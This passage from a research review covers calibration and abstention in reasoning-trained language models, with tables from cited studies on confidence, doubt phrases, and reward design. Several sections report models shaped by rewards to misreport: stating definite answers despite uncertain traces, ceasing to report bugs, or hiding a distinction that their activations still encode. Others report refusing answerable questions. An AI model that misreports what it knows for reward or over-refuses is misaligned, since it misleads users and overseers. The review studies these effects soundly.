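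This would fit the results of Li and colleagues, who found that SFT on math traces lowered the AUROC of the model's confidence before any reasoning from 0.594 to 0.526. Imitating traces had not taught the model to judge in advance whether it could solve a problem.

Yoon and colleagues also edited R1-Distill's traces and had the model state its confidence again after each edited version. GPT-4.1 removed the expressions of doubt from one version, and the alternatives and backtracking from another. These are the TriviaQA results:

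| Trace before the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Explicit reasoning about confidence made little difference. Without phrases like "I think" and "maybe", the model became overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. It gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were mostly right. The doubt phrases seem to have lowered its stated confidence to a more suitable level without helping it judge which answers were right.

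Removing the alternatives worsened both measures, but this edit overlaps with the removal of doubt. In a printed example about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the version with doubt removed still contains "Wait, maybe it's from another country", and the version with alternatives removed has also lost its "I think". Neither version has many doubt phrases left, so the drop in AUROC between them, from 0.837 to 0.734, is a fairer estimate of what the alternatives contributed.

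### Why a second study found worse calibration on facts

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, ran a similar comparison and reached a less favorable conclusion. They tested ordinary instruction-tuned models, models with SFT on reasoning traces, and models with further RL on top of that. These are the ECE values for the 32-billion-parameter models, where the SFT model is R1-Distill-Qwen again and the RL model is Skywork-OR1:

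| Benchmark | Instruction-tuned | SFT on traces | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
| FreshQA (facts, some recent) | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |

SFT on reasoning traces lowered calibration error on the reasoning benchmarks and raised it on the factual ones. RL then reversed almost all of the increase on SimpleQA at this size, but only about 15% of it in the 14-billion-parameter models.

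If all the calibration error was overconfidence, the big improvement on AIME after SFT came from accuracy rising from 9.7% to 65.7%, while average confidence went from about 85% to 90%. The RL model is stronger evidence of better calibration because its average confidence was lower, at about 70% under the same assumption, although its accuracy was also lower than the SFT model's, at 51.3%. AUROC rose at each stage, from 0.695 to 0.813 to 0.928, so confidence did become more informative.

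Both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, so different model pairs can't explain why they disagree about calibration on factual questions. The training method doesn't explain it either. In Yoon and colleagues' results, R1-Distill, which was trained without RL, was better calibrated on these questions than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and slightly better than Skywork-OR1 (an ECE of 0.042 against 0.052 on TriviaQA).

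The split between factual and reasoning questions doesn't explain the results well, because TriviaQA and NonambigQA are just as factual as SimpleQA, though much easier. R1-Distill got 73% right on TriviaQA and 7% on SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues found that it rarely gave a confidence below 55%, which does little harm to its calibration on TriviaQA but a great deal on SimpleQA.

The studies also asked for confidence differently. Zeng and colleagues had models write a percentage, whereas Yoon and colleagues offered the ten labeled ranges. Yoon and colleagues repeated their factual tests with a bare number, and those results sit much closer to Zeng and colleagues'. Each cell below gives the figure for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and then for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

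| Questions | Confidence format | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Labeled ranges | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Number | 72% → 72% | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| NonambigQA | Labeled ranges | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| NonambigQA | Number | 52% → 48% | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| FreshQA | Number | 35% → 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
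| SimpleQA | Number | 5% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

When the models state their confidence as a bare number, the reasoning model's ECE advantage shrinks from 0.087 to 0.011 on TriviaQA, disappears on NonambigQA and becomes a disadvantage on the harder sets. Format and difficulty account for most of the disagreement. The AUROC results are more consistent, with the reasoning model ahead in every row except SimpleQA, where the two are about level.

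Differences in how often the models declined to answer also affect the SimpleQA and FreshQA rows. Zeng and colleagues scored only attempted questions, and the instruction-tuned model declined far more questions than the others. On the questions that all the 32-billion-parameter models attempted, accuracy was almost identical, at 17% to 18%, and ECE was 0.591 for the instruction-tuned model, 0.640 after SFT and 0.600 after RL. SFT therefore added roughly five percentage points of overconfidence, and RL removed most of it.

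Neither study isolates the effect of adding traces. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained from the base model with SFT on 800,000 examples, a quarter of which weren't reasoning chains. Its instruction-tuned counterpart had different SFT data and also went through general-purpose RL.

### More reasoning in newer models

Work on newer models mostly varies how long an already trained model reasons, not how it is trained, so it tests the mechanism but does not replicate either 2025 study.

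In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The benchmark has only 200 questions, so the difference between standard and high means little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models for ranges that should contain the true values of quantities such as health statistics. More reasoning effort produced wider ranges, but they weren't significantly more likely to contain the true value.

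Reasoning can also worsen calibration. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after solving a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after reasoning and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, while its confidence on TriviaQA shifted much less. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reported more overconfidence with longer reasoning across a broad range of benchmarks, and *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reported the same on climate and health questions.

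The Pericles example suggests how this could happen. Ruling out Pericles should raise confidence in Cleisthenes if the model rejects wrong candidates more readily than right ones. But a model that rejects the right candidate for a bad reason will also become more confident. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) supports this reading. Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right, including for reasoning models.

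Repeated sampling shows a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and found that two wrong answers to the same problem agreed more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 problems, the chance that they agreed rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Confidence based on agreement between samples is therefore less reliable when the model reasons. In the same model, a high probability on the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but an incorrect one with reasoning on. So reasoning can improve a model's stated confidence, as it did for Qwen3 on TriviaQA, while making other confidence signals less reliable.

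### Doubt as a habit of style

If expressed doubt came from self-monitoring, a model should express it more often in attempts that fail. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 models. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses and ordinary models in 4% to 28%. Among text-only models, answers with an acknowledgment were correct 14 percentage points less often than answers without one.

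Nyandwi and colleagues treat that negative relationship as a sign that reasoning training strengthens the wrong behavior. It could equally be a good sign, because a model should express doubt when its answers are wrong. Comparing eight attempts at the same math problem is a more informative test because it holds difficulty constant. In the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B, attempts that expressed doubt were right about 9 percentage points less often than those that didn't. In the reasoning version, the difference was under 1 point. The reasoning model's doubt may have reflected how hard a problem was, but it gave little indication of which attempts would fail.

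They also report that confidence matched the strength of the reasoning about equally often in both kinds of model (on MATH-500, in 66.1% of responses from reasoning models and 67.9% of responses from the others). GPT-4o's labels for this match are less trustworthy because it was given the correct answer when it judged the trace.

Models can also use words of doubt after settling on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in a trace where the model settles, and finds "wait" and "but" among the most common markers of deliberation both before and after it. In medicine, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that became more accurate and better calibrated after training on another model's traces, although more of its reasoning steps were factually wrong. A hedged step was still about 23 points more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one, so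 hedging helped identify errors within a trace, but the amount of hedging barely changed as errors increased.

Better problem-solving doesn't guarantee better self-monitoring either. A survey by Liu and colleagues cites work by Sha and colleagues, who tested models only on digit-manipulation tasks. Long traces improved performance but made the models' confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Distilling large models' traces into small models had the same effect on confidence. The survey also cites a finding that DeepSeek R1 could not estimate the length of its own traces.

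### When training removes the doubt

Some training methods shorten reasoning traces, and the shorter traces often lose expressions of doubt. In self-distillation, the same model serves as teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes the correct solution, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". On 100 math problems, a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model used them 182.5 times per response when it worked alone and 8.8 times when it could see the full solution. Seeing the solution also shortened the average response from 13,054 tokens to 1,873.

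Kim and colleagues then ran SFT on 800 correct unaided responses and, separately, on 800 correct solution-guided ones. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. Every response in both sets was correct, so the damage came from how the model reached the answers. The sets differed in length as well as in how much doubt they expressed, so the researchers also ran ordinary GRPO with a penalty on each doubt word, even in correct responses. Accuracy fell again, though by less than under self-distillation. The responses also got shorter in this test, and penalizing "wait" probably also discourages the check that follows it.

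Self-distillation cut math accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, but in chemistry it raised scores faster than GRPO did and still shortened the responses. The chemistry results come from another team's training logs, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two subjects.

Kim and colleagues think the difference is task coverage, meaning how varied the problems are and how far the test problems depart from those in training. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the test questions are a held-out tenth of the same set. A model can learn the six procedures and rarely needs to express uncertainty. The math set has 14,000 varied problems, and the test problems come from outside the set.

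They tested the idea within math by training on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. At 512, further shortening began to hurt even the training score compared with GRPO. Self-distillation lowered accuracy on unfamiliar problems at every training-set size, most severely with the smallest sets. A narrow enough set of math problems reproduced the fast gains seen in chemistry, which suggests that the subject itself was not the cause. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the trained models' stated confidence also got worse.

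### The subject of the traces or the doubt in them

The RL models in *Thinking Out Loud* also give little support to the idea that calibration gains depend on the subject of the training data. DeepCoder-14B was trained with RL on code and Skywork-OR1 on math, yet each had a lower ECE than the SFT model it started from on all six benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues used, including those on science and general facts. The two models differ in size and developer, so comparing them can't show which subject improves calibration more.

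Expressed doubt explains more, though only part of its effect comes from the wording. In Yoon and colleagues' editing test, words of doubt brought the model's stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy, while trying alternatives made that confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding "maybe" to a set of traces will therefore probably lower average confidence and do little else. Traces that seriously test a second answer are more likely to help, whatever their domain.

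That conclusion rests on edited traces and prompts from a handful of models. A direct test would vary the subject of the traces and keep the amount of backtracking the same. Until someone runs that test, we can't rule out that the subject has a smaller effect.

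## Does training on math and code make models answer when they should abstain?

A model can rate its confidence sensibly and still answer a question it should have declined. Whether it declines depends partly on what its training rewarded, and training on math and code rarely rewards "I don't know".

### The incentive to guess

Suppose a model is 20% sure of its best answer to a math problem. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", including the math benchmarks MATH and Omni-MATH and the coding benchmark SWE-bench.

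A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the model is right with probability p, guessing earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\lambda$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). For the model that is 20% sure, the break-even penalty is a quarter of a point:

| Scoring rule | Guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong answers cost 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
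| Wrong answers cost 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| No penalty, but "I don't know" earns 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

In GRPO, the pressure to guess comes from problems that the model can sometimes solve. Suppose that in eight attempts at one problem, the model answers correctly twice, answers incorrectly five times, and says "I don't know" once. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training reinforces or discourages each attempt according to its distance from that average, so the correct attempts get +0.75 each and the other six, including "I don't know", get −0.25 each. If no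 attempt is correct, all eight earn 0 and nothing changes. Training therefore never directly penalizes abstention on problems the model always fails, and a model that stops abstaining on them has generalized from the problems it could solve.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with different penalties for wrong answers. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the average break-even penalty was 2.34. With penalties of 0.59 and 1.88, the trained model abstained on at most 3% of held-out problems, about as often as before training. With a penalty of 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training.

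With a penalty of 2.93, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose above 75%, the level at which answering is worthwhile under that penalty. It was also somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest. This is only one run of one small model, but together with the others it suggests that a penalty can easily teach a model to treat all problems alike when the aim was for it to judge each one separately.

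### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events too recent for the model's training data. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose, or leave the user's intention unclear. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Saying that information is missing counts as abstaining.

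Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. They were worse at abstaining even on math and science questions that researchers had made unanswerable by deleting the context before the final question. On the same benchmarks, s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems than Qwen2.5 did, so its reasoning training had improved its problem solving.

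One experiment tested whether more thinking would help by cutting off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Higher limits improved accuracy on answerable problems, but abstention didn't improve on the altered GSM8K problems and got worse on UMWP, a set of unanswerable math word problems. R1 Distill followed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

Both of these reasoning models learned from another model's traces, so the comparison can't show that RLVR caused the loss. Across Tülu 3's checkpoints, abstention on most kinds of question improved during SFT and DPO, then fell after RLVR training on math and instruction following. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the SFT data contained too few such questions. If so, the composition of the data contributed to the loss before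 RLVR began.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six pairs of newer reasoning and instruction-tuned models, including versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The reasoning models were better at answering answerable questions than at declining unanswerable ones, and this gap was much wider than in their instruction-tuned counterparts. However, the gap is an imperfect measure of how much reasoning training reduces abstention, because it also widens when the training makes a model better at answering.

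### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used RL to train four models on about 40,000 competition math problems. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They were told to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but that reply earned 0 reward because all the problems were solvable. After training, all four models refused fewer unanswerable questions, a loss the paper calls the hallucination tax. On UMWP, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable questions before training and 8% after.

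They then built Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter the training problems. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which can be identified from the average of the rest. SUM removes the words "starting with 1", so the average is no longer enough to identify the erased number. After ordinary RL, a model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. Two of the researchers judged 87% of a sample of o3-mini's alterations valid, so some of these problems probably still had answers.

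In a second set of runs, SUM problems replaced 10% of the training data. "I don't know" earned 1 point on those problems and still earned 0 on the solvable ones. Each cell gives the result of RL without SUM problems and then with 10%:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal of unanswerable questions** | | | | |
| UMWP (math) | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
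| SUM test set (math) | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| SelfAware (facts) | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| **Accuracy on answerable problems** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
| MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| AMC 2023 | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

For three of the four models, refusal rates ended far higher than before any RL. Accuracy mostly fell only slightly, though the drop reached 10 points on the AMC set, which has only 40 problems. A 10% share had little effect on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which needed 30%.

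A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question, including the capital of France, would score 100% on Shi and colleagues' SelfAware test. The study's answerable benchmarks wouldn't reveal this problem because they all test math. The SelfAware results may suggest that abstention learned from math carries over to facts, but they don't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

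Raising the share of unanswerable problems to 50% brought Qwen2.5-7B's average refusal rate to about 95%, but its accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 25%, while the instruction-tuned Qwen model's stayed between 50% and 53%. The reward helps explain the drops. Let q be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and p the model's chance of solving it if it is answerable. The expected reward is (1 − q)p for answering and q for saying "I don't know". When a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable, q is 0.1 in a 10% mixture, and guessing has the higher expected reward even if p is only 0.2 (0.18 against 0.10). In a 50% mixture, abstaining has the higher expected reward even if p is 0.9 (0.50 against 0.45). The 50% mixture also had half as many solvable problems to learn from, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

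### Abstain-R1 and the price of refusing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to explain its refusals. Training began with SFT on 4,600 examples, followed by GRPO on a mixture with about 30% SUM problems. The model earned 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable problem and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what was missing. It lost a point for refusing an answerable problem but none for a wrong answer.

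| Version | Refuses unanswerable questions | Identifies what is missing | Refuses answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Starting model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty for wrongly refusing | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
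| Abstain-R1 without unanswerable training data | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Abstain-R1 refused more of the unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1, which refused 52.2%. However, this test was built from the same groups of tasks as the SFT data, using the same process. On two benchmarks outside its training data, refusals rose by only 9 and 10 points.

The bottom row is the most direct evidence on the role of the data. Without unanswerable examples, the model almost never refused, and it had the highest accuracy in the table, 10 points above the full version. Abstain-R1 preserved performance on answerable questions relative to the starting model, as Liang and colleagues say, but it was less accurate than the same recipe without unanswerable problems because it refused questions that had answers. When Abstain-R1 did answer, it was right 71.9% of the time, against about 68%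 for the version without unanswerable data. The penalty for refusing answerable problems probably pushed that version further toward answering than an ordinary 1-or-0 reward would have.

Tsvilodub and colleagues' training experiment supports the same explanation, although its title credits efficient reasoning. They noticed that reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of a trace and then kept going. Their reward subtracts points for the sentences after that moment:

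$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions the missing information. A model that first mentions the missing information in sentence 10 earns 0.625 if it abstains after 40 sentences and 0.917 if it abstains after 12.

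This reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened traces by 44%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points. A reward for accuracy alone also improved abstention, with almost no change in trace length, so the models didn't need the efficiency term to learn to abstain. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the accuracy reward gave credit for declining them.

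### Math and code, or the missing unanswerable problems

Most of the evidence suggests that models answer when they should abstain because their training data lacks unanswerable problems. In the hallucination tax experiment, every run used math problems and the same algorithm, yet replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones raised the refusal rate from near zero to between 70% and 99% in three of the four models. If math itself discouraged abstention, training data that was still entirely math shouldn't have restored it.

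There is much less evidence on code. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) reports that no earlier work directly addressed when a code model should decline a task. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tried a prompt that allowed "I don't know" and told models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident. The models tended to write a program anyway. When asked about differences of two squares, one model wrote a program about sums of two squares. The result is qualitative and includes no comparison with models trained on other subjects.

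Bottman and Oblomkov ran a better test of the incentive in code. They asked a 3-billion-parameter code model whether short Python functions were correct. Answering "correct" always earned 0.3 points, while answering "buggy" earned points only with an input that exposed the bug. Before RL, the model identified 66% of the buggy programs. When a proven bug earned 0.39 points, the model soon stopped reporting bugs. When a proven bug earned 1.23 points, it identified 93% of the buggy programs but also called more than half of the correct programs buggy. Both runs used the same model, programs and algorithm, so the difference in points alone determined which mistake the model made.

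Math and code may still matter because developers use this kind of reward most often in those subjects. Their training sets consist of problems with reference answers or tests, so they include almost no questions whose right response is "this can't be answered". If this explanation is right, RLVR on any subject with problems selected the same way would have a similar effect.

The subject itself may still have a smaller effect. Textbook problems almost always have solutions, so a model trained on many of them might learn to supply whatever a problem leaves out. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the only math-specialized model in the hallucination tax experiment, was the hardest to teach to refuse, but it was also the smallest, so specialization may not be the reason.

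Three projects have already trained the models needed to answer this question, but none tested abstention. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 Distill model for 800 steps of GRPO on only math, only code, only science or only instruction following, then tested whether the resulting traces were useful for monitoring the models. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) also trained separate math and code models, and compared them by task accuracy. Ettinger and colleagues released single-domain versions of Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which go straight from pretraining to RL. An abstention test would need to check the format of the replies, because RL on code left one base model in *Can One Domain Help Others?* with inconsistent formatting on other tasks. A grader could mistake an inconsistently formatted reply for a refusal, or miss a real refusal.

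### What the models still notice

Models that abstain less after training still seem to notice when a question is unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their traces than in their final answers, which were often definite. In the *Abstain-R1* experiments, adding five examples to the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the untrained model's refusals from 9.4% to 59.2%. A model can't learn much from one such example, so it could probably already recognize many unanswerable questions.

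Bottman and Oblomkov looked for the same pattern in models' activations. They used RL to train models on logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and guaranteed a set reward for claiming that it did. Ten models ended up making this claim almost every time, but their activations still contained the distinction they had stopped reporting. A simple classifier fitted to activations from before RL, then applied to the trained models, could still separate puzzles where the statement followed from those where it didn't, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

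All of this concerns flaws in a question that any careful reader could find. A model needs self-knowledge when a question is sound but too hard for that particular model. The rewards in the hallucination tax and *Abstain-R1* experiments give no credit for abstaining on such questions. On a problem known to have an answer, a model that maximized either reward would guess even if it were only 1% sure.

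## Does calibration learned in one domain carry over to another?

Calibration rewards score the confidence that a model states along with its answer, so unlike the abstention rewards, they give the model credit for recognizing that a sound question is too hard for it. Computing these rewards requires knowing whether each answer is right, so researchers have mostly trained calibration on math, where a program can check the answers. People also ask models about medicine, history and many other subjects, so it matters whether calibration learned on math carries over to those subjects.

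### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which later work often uses as its baseline. The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward, and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score. A right answer at confidence 0.9 earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, while a wrong one at the same confidence earns 0 − 0.9² = −0.81. At confidence 0.5, the gain and the loss are both smaller:

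| Stated confidence | Right answer | Wrong answer | Average if right 90% of the time | Average if right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The honest confidence scores higher in both of the last two columns. In general, a model that is right with probability p and states p as its confidence scores p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

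Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Replacing the squared penalty with log loss would bring this problem back. A model with a 20% chance of being right would then average −0.30 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Under RLCR, the honest attempt averages 0.04, which is still better than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

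*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward as RLCR by considering when a model should abstain. Suppose a user wants an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t. The model gets 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Averaged over t from 0 to 1, a right answer with confidence q earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². Wu and colleagues first tried telling the model t in the prompt and setting the penalty for errors to match, but in those preliminary runs the model abstained about equally often whatever t was. So they had it state its confidence instead and applied the threshold afterwards.

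### From math to facts and science

Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and the other on 15,000 math problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence.

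Each copy of the model improved most on the subject it was trained on. Training on HotpotQA cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.03, and training on math cut ECE on math from 0.39 to 0.10. Outside the training subject, ECE fell by about half. Most of that gain came from the reward, not the instruction to analyze uncertainty before stating a confidence. On datasets other than HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 even without the written analysis, while an ordinary RLVR model had 0.39 with it.

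Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition math and tested it on SimpleQA's obscure facts. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on math and tested them on graduate science and two sets of factual questions. In their method, the model gives its confidence before and after reasoning. The first confidence should match the share of the model's attempts at that problem that succeed, and the second should match whether this answer is right. If two of eight attempts succeed, the first target is 0.25 for all eight, and the second is 1 for the two successful attempts and 0 for the rest. The table gives results for confidence after reasoning. "Before" in the table means before calibration training, and Wu and colleagues use a smoothed version of ECE.

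| Training → test | Model size | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR: HotpotQA → six other datasets | 7B | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 | 56% |
| RLCR: math → five non-math datasets | 7B | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 51% |
| Wu and colleagues: math → SimpleQA | 4B | 0.821 → 0.459 | 0.561 → 0.704 | 6% |
| CALIBER: math → GPQA | 7B | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 38% |
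| CALIBER: math → GPQA | 30B | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 | 58% |
| CALIBER: math → TriviaQA | 7B | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 63% |
| CALIBER: math → TriviaQA | 30B | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 | 57% |
| CALIBER: math → SimpleQA | 7B | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 5% |
| CALIBER: math → SimpleQA | 30B | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 | 5% |

Calibration error fell in every row. Ordinary RLVR on the same math problems raised ECE on all three of Finlay and colleagues' outside tests, at both model sizes, so the improvement isn't just a side effect of more training on math. For the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609. Damani and colleagues also found higher ECE outside the training subject after ordinary RLVR. Overconfidence learned on math can therefore carry over too.

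For the smaller CALIBER model on GPQA, ECE fell by more than three-quarters, but AUROC did not change. The model had learned to state lower confidence in general, but its confidence was no better at separating right science answers from wrong ones. In the other rows, AUROC also rose, by between 0.05 and 0.26, so for most of the models, confidence did become a better guide to which answers were wrong.

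On SimpleQA, the model trained by Wu and colleagues learned to give some answers lower confidence than others, but its confidence was still far too high overall. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and if all its calibration error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 52%, down from about 88%. This result supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that calibration is a skill a model can learn independently of factual knowledge.

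The split was even sharper for confidence taken from the critic, a second network that the training algorithm uses to predict the reward. The critic's ranking of answers carried over to SimpleQA much better than its overall level of confidence. On very hard math problems, it had an AUROC of 0.881 and a calibration error of 0.061. On SimpleQA, its AUROC was still 0.734, slightly better than that of stated confidence, but its calibration error was 0.665.

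Finlay and colleagues also show that better calibration on math doesn't guarantee better transfer. They swapped CALIBER's two targets, so that confidence after reasoning had to match the success rate on the problem. With the targets swapped, the smaller model's ECE was slightly better on math (0.024 against 0.028), but worse on TriviaQA (0.128 against 0.082) and much worse on SimpleQA (0.529 against 0.296).

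### Between math and code

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, come closest to isolating the effect of the training domain on calibration. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on either 9,500 math problems or 9,500 coding problems and tested each copy on both subjects. They did this with four training methods: ordinary GRPO, RLCR, DCPO (which rewards the answer and the confidence separately), and their own method, CREDO.

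CREDO doesn't have the model write a number. It adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes

$$q = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

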